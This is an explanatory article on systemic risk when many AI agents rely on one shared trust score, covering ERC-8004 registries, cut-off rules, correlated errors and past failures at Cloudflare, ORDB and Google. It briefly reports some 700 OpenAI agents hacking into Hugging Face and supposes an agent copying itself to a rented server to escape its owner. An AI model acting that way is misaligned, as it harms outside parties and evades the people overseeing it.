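# Systemic risk when many AI agents rely on the same automated trust signal

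## What an automated trust signal is and how AI agents use one

An automated trust signal is a score, rating, badge or verdict about a party that software checks before dealing with that party. Credit scores and seller ratings on shopping sites are similar. AI agents have begun to use such signals to decide which other agents and services to hire, pay or let into an account. If many agents consult the same signal, a mistake or sudden change in it reaches all of them at about the same time, and a fault that would have made one agent lose a little money can make the whole population lose its money or its supplier. Finance has long experience of this problem with credit ratings. The danger for AI agents is still mostly inferred, because as of December 2026 there is no documented case of a failure spreading through a population of agents via a shared trust score.

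An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It usually relies on a large language model to choose the steps and on tools (a browser, a code interpreter, a wallet) to carry them out. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives a similar definition. It also compares today's agents with those in the older field of multi-agent systems, which has studied trust between programs for decades, and finds that current agents lack mechanisms for trust and reputation. Companies and standards groups have since done a good deal of work to build them.

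A *relying agent* is an agent that consults a trust signal before it delegates a task, pays or grants access. The *provider* is the agent or service that would receive the task, payment or access. The *rater* is whoever or whatever produces the signal.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a company's agent has to get a contract translated into Japanese and cannot do the job well itself.

1. It searches a directory for providers that advertise legal translation and finds forty.
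2. It looks up the score that a rater has published for each of them.
3. It compares those scores with a requirement, say at least 80 out of 100. Thirty-one providers drop out.
4. It chooses among the remaining nine on price and speed, sends the contract and pays.
5. When the translation comes back it reports how the job went, and the report joins the record from which the rater computes the next score.

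None of these steps requires human review. The last step also makes the score depend on the decisions it influences, since a provider that nobody hires gets no new reports.

The same comparison can control access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that agents doing routine and reversible work could hold standing permissions while their reputation score stays above a set threshold. A sudden drop in the score would cancel their access tokens along the whole chain of delegation. The paper does not measure how often anyone already does this.

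An agent often doesn't need a published trust score. It can do the task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or go back to a provider that has served it well. A score matters most when the agent doesn't know the provider.

### Reputation, trust and identity

In ordinary speech "reputation" and "trust" are near-synonyms. Tomašev and colleagues separate them. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is the private, "context-dependent threshold" that the delegating agent sets. A provider with a score of 85 may be good enough to translate a restaurant menu and not good enough to translate a patient's medical record. Its reputation is the same in both cases; the requirement differs. (The paper also uses "trust" for the delegating agent's degree of belief that the provider will do the task as intended. On that reading the threshold is the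 amount of belief that the task demands.)

Relying agents share the same reputation score by design, but their requirements can differ. If a thousand agents read the same score and each has a different requirement, they will not all act alike when the score changes.

Ratings also differ from identity checks, which establish who a party is but don't estimate how it is likely to behave. The Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026, is an identity system. It extends the domain name system, which already identifies websites, to AI agents. In *AI agents still have a trust problem*, Sine (2026) explains that it would let a business verify who operates an agent and whether the agent's software or ownership has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, a domain-name company that contributed to the standard. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes several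 competing proposals and the commercial interests behind them.

An identity check doesn't establish how an agent behaves, as Sine's own example shows. A company uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys that agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's own products. A good identity service would reveal the change of owner, but only a record of results or a fresh test can show whether the agent's recommendations are any worse under the new owner. Some proposals conflate identity with conduct. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Such a registry would need to judge agents' behaviour as well as check their names.

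### Signals in use in 2026

On-chain feedback registries collect ratings from past clients on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single operator can secretly rewrite. The main example is ERC-8004, described in the next part.

Security scanners examine the tools and "skills" (packages of instructions and code) that an agent can load, and publish a verdict on each one, such as "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious". An agent platform can refuse to install anything with a bad verdict.

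With bot scores, the AI agent is the one being assessed. A protection service estimates how likely it is that each request to a website came from automated software. The site then uses that estimate to admit, challenge or block the visitor.

Leaderboards rank language models by test results or people's votes. Software that routes requests among models can use the ranking to pick one.

Payment companies run programmes for verified agents. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, surveys these programmes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases by AI agents in travel and retail, and Visa's data show agent-initiated transactions moving from pilot to real deployment within a year. Shikiar wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, limits set by the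 person it acts for, and authority that this person can withdraw at any time. Such verification can show a merchant that a real customer authorised the agent to spend up to $300, but not how often the agent's orders end in disputes.

These signals differ in how much they leave the relying agent to decide. An agent that receives a score from 0 to 100 sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, whereas a verdict of "safe" applies the rater's threshold to every agent. In the vocabulary of Tomašev and colleagues, the private threshold has moved into the public record. Two populations of agents can therefore share a rater to the same extent and still differ a lot in how uniformly they behave.

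### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first proposed it in August of that year so that agents from different organisations could find and deal with one another without an existing relationship. Its designers have since reworked it. It consists of three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain.

The *Identity Registry* gives every agent a number and a token of the same technical type as NFT collectibles. The token points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. Owners can sell the token, and the agent's history goes with it.

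*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a developers' guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, describes how the *Reputation Registry* collects feedback on agents. Any blockchain address can post a number about any agent, with up to two tags for what the number measures and an optional link to a longer review, which can include proof of payment. The only firm restriction is that an agent's owner and operators cannot rate it. Because posting is easy, raw scores are easy to manipulate.

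The *Validation Registry* is for checks on particular pieces of work. An agent asks a named validator to examine a job, and the validator returns a result from 0 to 100. One kind of validator repeats the task and forfeits a deposit if it reports dishonestly. Others rely on special hardware or a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output. The newer text of the standard, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, adds "trusted judges".

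The design calls for stronger checks when more value is at risk, with examples ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. In practice, the stronger tier is missing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no Validation Registry in operation on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, and Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. For an expensive job, an agent must either arrange validation with an outside service or rely on client feedback.

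Singh describes how one agent hires another through ERC-8004. The buyer's agent searches the Identity Registry for agents with the right skill, fetches a candidate's file and checks the candidate's reputation. It then negotiates over A2A, a protocol Google started for messages between agents, or calls the seller's service directly through MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting agents to tools. It pays by x402, a Coinbase-led method for making payments inside ordinary web requests, and afterwards posts feedback that references the payment.

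The registry deliberately publishes no official score. Early in the discussion of the standard, participants argued that a single aggregate score would encourage monopoly and gaming, so the registry stores the raw ratings and lets others calculate scores from them. Quicknode, another infrastructure company, runs an explorer with its own reputation formula. One participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* extended the concern to the registry itself, objecting that even a single registry would force every agent to use one method of finding and identifying others. Everyone therefore has the same data, but there may be many scores or only a few. If most relying agents get their score from one popular explorer, they effectively share a score, even if the standard was meant to prevent that.

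Adoption has been quick, at least nominally. The first two registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, and by September Singh counted more than twenty networks with registries. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration on the three busiest networks.

| Blockchain | Agents registered by 13 May 2026 | With a valid registration file | With a valid file and at least one service endpoint |
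|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% |

A service endpoint is an address where other software can use the agent, so the last column comes closest to counting the agents that somebody could hire, at about 12,000 out of 173,000. Many of the rest are placeholders that their owners created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced nearly half of all the agents.

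Later counts are larger and harder to reconcile. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, and more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June. ASPERN's *Rating changes*, a page from a tracking site with no established record, showed 2,358,039 registrations at the end of November. Differences in what each source counts probably explain as much of that gap as growth does. According to the same tracker, only 236,802 agents, about one in ten, had any rating, and 92% of those had exactly one rater, so the public record for most rated agents is a single client's opinion.

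None of these figures shows how many agents rely on the ratings, which is the number that matters most for systemic risk. Public data do not include it because looking up a score through an ordinary network node leaves no entry on the blockchain. The registries record who gives and receives ratings, but not who reads them. Singh writes that real systems already read them but gives no number.

### Why agents would share a signal

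Suppose 1,000 relying agents use a score from 0 to 100 that a single rater publishes about one provider. A careful private check of the provider, with a few trial jobs and someone to mark them, would cost $2. If every agent ran its own check, they would spend $2,000 in total to learn the same fact. A rater can run the check once and publish the result.

Some trades happen only because checking a trust signal costs less than vetting the other party. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for small, simple tasks, negotiating and verifying can cost more than the task is worth, and that higher trust reduces the cost of monitoring. An agent with a 50-cent job won't pay $2 to vet a stranger, so it will either look up a score or not hire the stranger.

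A shared signal also substitutes for a platform. A marketplace stores its reviews in one company's database, and a card network mediates between buyer and seller when a payment goes wrong. Agents that work across many companies and countries have no such common operator. Singh's guide presents the public registry as a substitute, though Alchemy sells access to the blockchains in question and benefits if developers agree.

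A trust score also gives providers a reason to behave well, even towards clients they will never meet again, because a good record brings in work and a damaged one limits future earnings. This incentive grows with the number of clients that read the record. If 10 of the 1,000 relying agents consult the score, a provider that botches a job risks losing 10 customers, but if all 1,000 do, it risks losing its whole business. Wider reliance therefore strengthens the deterrent, but it also makes a wrong score more dangerous.

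Arguments for a common record extend well beyond commerce. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) called in November for an AI credit system, a proposal so far backed only by Lopez and Lopez's own organisation, the AI Rights Institute. The essay starts from California's lawsuit against OpenAI over an incident in which about 700 of the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California knew whom to sue in that case, but Lopez then imagines an agent with its own funds that has copied itself to a rented server and has no traceable owner. Lopez grants that nobody has yet documented such a system.

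*What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, from the AI Rights Institute, explains the reasoning behind the proposal more fully. People's records affect their job applications, insurance and loans, and most people behave well partly for that reason. AI systems need computing power, so an agent would have something to lose if a bad record made it harder to get. The institute has a stake in whether this reasoning holds because it is building a reputation tracker called RNWY. Two readers, signing themselves Sol and Caedris, replied that such systems can become coercive if the wrong people control them or if they harden into "score-based exclusion". A bad record also wouldn't deter an agent that could escape it, and an agent able to copy itself to a new server can presumably register a new name there.

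### Risk to one agent and risk to the system

*Exposure* is the most that a relying agent, or all of them together, can lose to a provider. If each of the 1,000 relying agents can have up to $100 of prepaid work outstanding with the provider at any time, each agent's exposure is $100 and the population's is $100,000.

Now suppose the provider has turned dishonest. If one agent misjudges it, that agent loses $100 and posts a negative report that warns the other 999. Its owner can budget for that loss as an ordinary business risk. But if the score is wrong and all 1,000 agents act on it in the same hour, they can lose $100,000 in total before the first negative report appears, too late to warn any of them.

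A score that is wrongly low can do as much harm. Suppose a fault at the rater lowers an honest and competent provider's score from 82 to 78. The provider would lose only a thousandth of its trade if one agent left, but if all 1,000 leave, it may have to close, and the agents must all find a substitute at the same time, perhaps from suppliers that cannot handle the extra demand.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that many parties fail or withdraw together, so that the system stops doing its job. An agent's owner cannot see this risk by looking at that agent alone, because the danger is that many agents make mistakes at the same time. Each owner's chance of a bad outcome may be small, and may even be lower than it would be without the score, because a professional rater makes fewer mistakes than a hurried private check.

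In the starting version of the example, each relying agent sets its own minimum score. Some accept a provider at 60, while others require 95. When the provider's score falls from 82 to 78, it loses only the customers whose minimum lies between those two numbers.

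## Threshold rules and cliff effects

An agent with a minimum score follows a *threshold rule*: it says yes to a provider whose score is at or above a cut-off and no to one whose score is below. If s is the provider's score and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the agent's cut-off, the agent delegates when s ≥ τ. To find the provider's total demand, count the agents whose cut-off its score meets. With N relying agents,

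D(s) = N × F(s),

where F(s) is the share of agents whose cut-off is at or below s. If the score drops from s to a lower value s′, the provider loses N × [F(s) − F(s′)] agents. These are the agents with a cut-off above s′ but not above s.

Suppose a provider's score falls from 91 to 89. The effect on 1,000 relying agents depends on where their cut-offs lie.

| Cut-offs of the 1,000 agents | Agents that delegate at 91 | Agents that delegate at 89 | Agents lost |
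|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Spread evenly from 70 to 100 | 700 | 633 | 67 |
| 600 at 90, the other 400 spread evenly from 70 to 100 | 880 | 253 | 627 |

If the cut-offs are spread evenly between 70 and 100, 21/30 of the agents accept the provider before the fall and 19/30 accept it afterwards. If every cut-off is 90, all the agents stop accepting the provider. This is a *cliff effect*, in which a small change in a rating crosses a cut-off and causes a large, abrupt change in behaviour. A cliff exists wherever many cut-offs coincide, even if some differ, as the last row shows.

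When all agents use the same cut-off, a provider's losses depend on whether its score falls below that cut-off, and hardly at all on how far it falls. If every cut-off is 90, a provider can slide from 100 to 90 without losing a customer and then lose all of them at 89.9. If the cut-offs are spread evenly, it loses about 33 agents for each point its score falls, down to 70. Spreading the cut-offs doesn't make the agents more lenient overall, but the first few lost customers warn the provider while it still has most of its income. The drawback is that the provider loses some customers in every bad week, whereas with a common cut-off, a provider comfortably above it would have steadier trade.

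For AI agents, F is unknown, since the public registries don't even record who looks up a score.

### Why an agent would want a sharp cut-off

For a single agent, a sharp cut-off is often the best rule available. Suppose that a job done well brings the agent a net gain of g, that a botched or stolen job costs it L, and that a provider with score s does the job well with probability p. If the alternative is to leave the job undone, delegating pays when p × g ≥ (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

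p ≥ L / (g + L).

As long as the probability of success, p, rises with the score, an agent's decision switches from no to yes at a single score. In the simplest case, the score is p in per cent. An agent that stands to gain $10 or lose $90 should then set its cut-off at 90.

Agents with different stakes should choose different cut-offs. For the same $10 gain, an agent that could lose $30 should accept a provider that scores 75 or higher, while one that could lose $190 should require at least 95. If all the agents in a population use 90, their stakes alone probably don't explain it.

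The formula also shows that an agent near its own cut-off expects to gain or lose little. At a score of 91, the agent with $90 at risk expects to make $1 on the job, and at 89 it expects to lose $1. If 1,000 such agents leave when the score falls from 91 to 89, each is right to leave and avoids an expected loss of $1, but the provider loses all its business.

Threshold rules also have practical advantages. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, and an auditor who has the score and the cut-off can check any decision afterwards. Providers know what score they need. When the relying agent is built on a language model, a persuasive message or instructions hidden in a provider's web page might sway the model, but they can't change the result of a numerical comparison that runs outside it.

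A sharp cut-off suits decisions that an agent can't carry out partially or undo, such as handing over a password. It also suits signals that separate good from bad with few cases near the line. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, scores each request from 1 (certainly automated) to 99 (certainly human). One example rule in its *Challenge bad bots* blocks requests that score exactly 1, where the risk of stopping a real person is minimal. For the less certain scores from 2 to 29, the company suggests a challenge, a test that lets legitimate visitors through.

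### Why cut-offs coincide

Software defaults are probably the most powerful cause. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* lists fixed groups for traffic: a score of 1 is "automated", 2 to 29 is "likely automated" and 30 to 99 is "likely human". A site owner who uses the built-in settings chooses how to treat each group but can't move the boundaries. Drawing the line at 20 instead of 30 requires a custom rule, and according to Cloudflare's *Custom rules*, only customers with a Bot Management subscription can use the score in one.

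Owners who do write their own rules can copy Cloudflare's examples, which use a threshold of 30. Cloudflare also advises them to study their own traffic first, start with a low threshold and raise it over time. Thresholds would vary more if owners followed this advice, but the documentation doesn't show how many do.

A common cut-off can also affect the scores themselves. Cloudflare's pattern-matching system occasionally assigns a score of exactly 29 to traffic that the company has identified as automated but is still assessing. That score is in effect a decision to block the traffic at any site that blocks everything below 30, though a site that blocks only below 20 will let it in.

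Settings also spread by copying. In March 2008 a mail administrator asked a mailing list why his server had begun to reject almost all mail. He had recently added a configuration line that consulted a blocklist that had closed in 2006 (Vazquez-Abrams, 2008, *Rejecting valid mail (including this mailing list)*). He had probably copied the line from an old guide.

Round numbers and published tiers also push users towards the same cut-offs. Someone setting a minimum score out of 100 is more likely to pick 80 or 90 than 83, and a rater that awards a "gold" badge at 90 encourages its users to require gold. If a scanner reports only "safe" or "malicious", its users can't choose their own cut-off. In finance, cut-offs bunched because regulations and contracts specified particular credit ratings, and clauses of this kind drained cash from the insurer AIG in 2008.

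### Scores that hover at the cut-off

A score is an estimate, so it can move slightly each time the rater recomputes it, even if the provider hasn't changed. Suppose a provider's score averages 90 and each hourly update contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. If every agent's cut-off is 90, each update is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. The provider's status then changes at half of all updates, or about 12 times a day, and all 1,000 agents leave or come back each time.

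This *flicker* doesn't reflect changes in quality, but it is wasteful because agents cancel work in progress and hire substitutes that they drop an hour later. It becomes much rarer as a provider's average rises further above the cut-off. With an average of 92, the status changes about once a day, and with 93, about once a fortnight. Providers therefore have reason to keep their averages well above a shared cut-off, and those that can't will bear most of the disruption.

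Raters can reduce flicker in their scores by averaging. Cloudflare, for example, uses a cookie to link one visitor's requests and scores the pattern, so it mistakes fewer real people for bots. But an average responds more slowly when a provider actually does turn bad.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Older automated trust services have failed in ways that show how threshold rules respond when the signal is wrong.

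On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network stopped delivering web pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to the file that supplies its bot-scoring model with "features", the traits of a request that the model uses to compute a score. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally holds about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the scoring module failed.

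The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software a customer used. The new version returned error pages for any traffic that depended on the scoring module. The old version kept traffic moving but gave every request, including those from real visitors, a bot score of zero. Cloudflare writes that customers on the old version with rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", which means that their sites turned away real visitors. It doesn't give a count. Customers on the old version whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

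Zero isn't a point on the scale. The company's documentation defines it as "not computed". But it is a number, and it is smaller than 30, so what happens to a visitor with a zero depends on how the site owner phrased the rule:

- "Block if the score is below 30" blocks the visitor.
- "Block if the score is 1, and challenge if it is above 1 and below 30" lets the visitor through, because zero meets neither condition.

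Cloudflare's current examples include both versions, and the company already recommended the first before the outage. Two sites can follow Cloudflare's advice and use the same threshold but still treat a missing score in opposite ways.

Varied cut-offs would not have helped here. A site that blocks scores below 10 rejects a score of zero, as does one that blocks scores below 50, so the demand function D(0) is zero for any spread of cut-offs between 1 and 99. Varying the cut-offs protects against a small change in the score, but not against an error that drops it to zero.

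The first errors reached customers between 11:20 and 11:28. For a while the network repeatedly recovered and failed, because a new file came out every five minutes and some of the files were good. This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files. By 14:30 they had restored an earlier file they knew was good, and most traffic recovered. Everything was working normally at 17:06.

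Meanwhile, most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel, because the login page used a human-verification service that had also failed. A site owner who saw a blocking rule turning away real visitors may have had no way to switch it off.

The outage also shows that a service can do better by continuing without a signal than by stopping. At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services to an older version of the traffic-handling software, where the same fault did less damage. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its sources of reputation data during the outage and became less accurate at detecting spam, but the company observed no critical effect on customers. The filter had other evidence to use, whereas a rule that blocks any score below 30 relies on the score alone.

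### The ORDB blocklist

The Open Relay Database (ORDB) listed mail servers that would forward messages for anyone, which made them useful to spammers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Open Relay Database Ceases as Spammers Evolve* (2006) put the list at about 225,000 servers. A receiving mail server looked up each sender in the list through the domain name system, the internet's address book. If the lookup returned any answer, the sender was on the list and the server refused the message.

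By 2006 spammers had moved on to hijacked home computers, and the Danish volunteers who ran ORDB closed it on 18 December. Their closing notice, which Groothuis reposted in *ORDB.org shutting down* (2006), urged system owners to remove their ORDB checks immediately. Many didn't, and for fifteen months their servers kept sending queries that timed out, while mail continued to arrive.

On 25 March 2008, the defunct blocklist ORDB began answering queries again and reported every address on the internet as an open relay. Siles (2008), in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, reports that mail servers still consulting it immediately began to reject all incoming mail. The senders had not changed. Siles adds that many spam filters used ORDB by default, so some of the administrators may never have chosen it.

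Siles could not establish why the list had changed its behaviour. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, report that several closed lists have done the same, usually to force administrators to reconfigure their servers and to stop the unwanted queries. Someone other than the list's operator can also cause this. After another list, blackholes.us, closed, a different company received its old network addresses and grew tired of the queries that kept arriving. According to DShield's *Check your email servers*, that company set up a server that in effect answered "spammer" to all of them.

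No single change to the relying servers could fix the problem for everyone, because each administrator had to delete the line separately. Siles's mail provider did so within a day, but others took weeks. In McGrath (2008), *need ordb.org removed from Red Hat MX mail servers*, a message sent on 7 April bounced on 12 April, eighteen days after the list became active again. The sender, who worked at Dell, asked the software company Red Hat to fix its servers. Red Hat replied that it didn't use the list and that the recipient's mail server had refused the message.

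The failure was total for those who relied on ORDB, but few did. Al Iverson, a specialist in mail delivery, called it "a peripheral blacklist at best" and knew of no evidence that the largest mail providers used it. Aarnio (2008), in *emails in jeopardy*, counted about a dozen recipient domains that were bouncing mail from the Linux kernel's mailing lists. The same fault in a dominant list would have caused far greater loss.

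### Google's warning on the whole web

Google keeps a list of websites that install malicious software and puts a warning beside them in its search results. On the morning of 31 January 2009, nearly every result carried the warning. Marissa Mayer, then in charge of Google's search products, said that day that someone had entered a single slash, "/", in the list as if it were the address of a harmful site, and that Google's software took the slash to match every web address (Eddy, 2009, *Human Error Caused Google Glitch*).

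The search engine applied the list automatically, and users who clicked on a result saw a warning page instead of the site. Google sends out updates in stages, so the errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 Pacific time and disappeared between 7:10 and 7:25, after engineers restored the previous file. Each user had the problem for about 40 minutes. Staged release can contain a bad update, but here the last users received the file 13 minutes after the first, too soon for anybody to notice and stop it. Google promised stricter checks on the file.

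The warning page linked to StopBadware, a non-profit that helped Google set its criteria. So many people followed the link that StopBadware's site went down too, as Claburn reports in *Google Typo Causes Malware Warning Misfire* (2009). StopBadware compared the surge to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic. A business that serves as everyone's fallback can expect a similar surge when a shared signal marks the first choice as untrustworthy.

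Gmail used the same faulty filter that morning, but as one of hundreds of signals. *This morning's spam filter issue* (Taylor, 2009) reports that Gmail sent some legitimate mail to spam folders between 6:00 and 8:00, and that Google had moved most of it back by the next day. So the same mistake caused warnings on nearly all search results but misplaced only part of the mail. The comparison is imperfect because Google published no counts, and a message without a web link may have given the filter nothing to match. Still, it is consistent with what happened to Cloudflare's email filter, which also lost one of several sources and kept working.

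When a search engine marks every site as dangerous, people naturally conclude that the search engine is faulty. An agent that looks up one provider at a time and compares its score with a cut-off can't tell that the trust signal is faulty, unless its developers have told it to check other scores too.

### Missing scores that look like bad scores

A bad score means the rater assessed the provider and rated it poorly, while a missing score means the rater made no assessment, perhaps because it was out of order or had no record of the provider. The Google warnings were false bad scores. The Cloudflare zeros were missing scores that blocking rules treated as bad ones. ORDB's users received no signal for fifteen months, which their servers treated as a clean record, and then received a false bad score.

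Careless software will mistake a rater's errors for judgements, usually because the rater reports both through the same channel. Spamhaus, which runs several large mail blocklists, announced in 2021 that it would send error codes in reply to queries with a mistyped list name, queries through public servers and excessive numbers of queries. These codes arrive in the same form as an ordinary listing. Spamhaus' *Using our public mirrors* warns that software which doesn't recognise them may treat every sender as listed, or every sender as not listed.

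Some users of Plesk, a control panel for web servers, stopped receiving mail after copying an example from its settings page, according to a complaint on its forum, *Stop using zen.spamhaus.org as a DNSBL example on the mail server settings*. The example was a Spamhaus list, and the problem affected those whose servers sent DNS queries through a public service such as Google's. The complaint says the average user has never heard of the distinction between public DNS services and others, and knows only that the mail has stopped.

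Mail administrators can check whether a blocklist is broken with two queries. By convention, a working blocklist always lists the dummy address 127.0.0.2 and never lists another, 127.0.0.1.

| State of the list | Reply for 127.0.0.2 | Reply for 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Listed | Not listed |
| Dead and silent | No listing | No listing |
| Listing the whole internet | Listed | Listed |

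Lewis and Sergeant recommend that administrators run such tests periodically, but they report that popular lists serve tens of thousands of sites whose operators monitor them poorly. A rater of AI agents could similarly publish dummy providers with known scores. The test would catch a fault that affects every score but miss one that lowers a single honest provider's score from 91 to 89.

An agent that finds a score missing can *fail closed*, which means refusing to deal, or *fail open*, which means going ahead. An outage at the rater stops all trade that depends on it if every agent fails closed, and lets a dishonest provider do business if they all fail open. An agent can choose between the two using the formula for a single agent's cut-off, where p is now the chance that a provider without a score does the job well. The agent that could gain $10 or lose $90 should go ahead only if p is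 at least 90%.

How an agent should treat a missing score depends on why it is missing. During an outage, every provider loses its score at once, so the loss isn't evidence about any of them, and yesterday's score is probably still a good guide. Cloudflare's engineers used much the same reasoning when they restored an old file. If a provider has never had a score, the agent has no earlier one to use, and the provider could be an honest beginner or a cheat who has just changed names.

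Most AI agents have no score. ASPERN's tracker found ratings for only about one in ten registered agents. A missing score can also be mistaken for a zero here, because a program on Ethereum that reads a stored number nobody has set gets zero. An agent that checks a provider's average rating without first checking how many ratings there are will therefore rate a brand-new provider as the worst on the market.

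## Shared errors and the case for and against monoculture

A rater that is working normally still makes mistakes. Suppose a dishonest provider offers its services to the 1,000 relying agents, each of which could lose $100, and a check on the provider has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If every agent runs its own independent check, about 50 of them lose their money, with a standard deviation of about 7. If they all use one shared check, there is a 95% chance that nobody loses anything and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average loss is 50 agents, or $5,000, in both cases, but sharing the check makes the loss vary much more around that average.

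Most real populations would fall somewhere between these two cases. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur together because the deciders share a source. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how strong this tendency is, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. If p is the probability of a wrong pass, each agent's result has variance p(1 − p), and any two agents' results have covariance ρp(1 − p). Summing over N agents, the number that wrongly pass the provider has

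variance = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 agents and p = 5%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Average number of agents that lose money | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 138 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times what it would be with independent checks, because the formula multiplies ρ by the number of other agents. At that correlation, if one agent wrongly passes the provider, the chance that any particular other agent does so too rises only from 5% to 14.5%.

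Now suppose the shared check is more accurate and errs only 2% of the time. The average loss falls from $5,000 to $2,000, so each owner has good reason to switch if they consider only their own agent. But the population now has a 1 in 50 chance of losing the whole $100,000, whereas with independent checks the chance that even 100 agents lose money is less than one in a billion. If 100 dishonest providers turn up in a year and the rater's mistakes about them are unrelated, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets past every agent.

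Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on who would bear a total loss and how much they could absorb. If each owner can write off $100, the shared check is better. If one insurer covers all the agents and can pay out only $50,000, independent checks may be better even though they cost more on average.

### Why a larger population doesn't dilute a shared error

Insurers usually reduce risk by covering more customers, but this works only when losses are independent and average out, not when they share a cause. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze this problem for a population of AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products use. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names.

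In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One is a common shock that costs every agent M on average and occurs with probability p. The other is a loss of the agent's own, independent of everyone else's, with average μ. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst outcomes. If τ is 95%, for example, it is the average over the worst 5%. As the population grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

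M p / (1 − τ) + μ,

provided that p is no larger than 1 − τ. The number of agents doesn't appear in this expression, so adding more of them can't lower it. Without a common shock, the limit is just μ, the ordinary average loss.

The same equation fits a shared trust signal if a mistake in the signal hits every agent. With the shared check that errs 2% of the time, M is $100 and μ is zero, so the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of outcomes is $40 per agent, however many agents there are. With independent checks that err 5% of the time, the expected shortfall is about $10 per agent for 100 agents, $6.50 for 1,000 and barely more than $5 for a million. The shared check therefore has a lower average loss but a much larger loss in the worst outcomes.

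Nagaraj and Lee state that their parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to any real deployment. The theorem establishes that a floor exists under these assumptions, but not how high it is for actual agents. They also show that a floor can arise without a shared model if agents defer to one another more under stress, which is a form of herding.

### Same signal, same model, same data

A *trust monoculture* is a population in which most relying agents depend on one signal, or on signals built from the same data or method. Adding a second rater may not end the monoculture, because the new rater may use the same data or method as the first.

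Shared error is clearest when a whole population relies on one published score, because a fault in whatever produces the score affects everyone. Such a fault can be hard to notice. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents errors on two leaderboards that rank AI agents, including a grader that never ran and a cost that the software counted twice. The results looked ordinary, but the errors were large enough to change the rankings. A second rater with its own software would help in this case.

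A second rater helps less if both raters use the same language model to judge providers, and a customer can't always tell whether they do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

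Raters can also use different models and still draw on the same data. ERC-8004 lets anyone compute a score from its public feedback, but most rated agents have had only one client, so every formula for scoring such an agent starts from that client's opinion.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case. Some mistakes come from randomness in training, and retraining with a different random seed can remove them. Others come from an unrepresentative sample, and retraining on the same sample won't help much. Suppose 1 in 100 honest providers is of some unusual type. A random sample of 100 records of honest providers has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, and every model trained on the sample may then reject such providers. Reducing that chance below 1% takes about 460 records,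 and training more models on the original 100 would not reduce it.

### How often language models err together

Kim and colleagues collected hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine model judges and counted the items on which all nine were wrong.

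| Study | Models and items | Shared errors found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 models, 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 12.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 models, 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges, 1,000 items | All nine wrong on 51 items | Fewer than 1 item |

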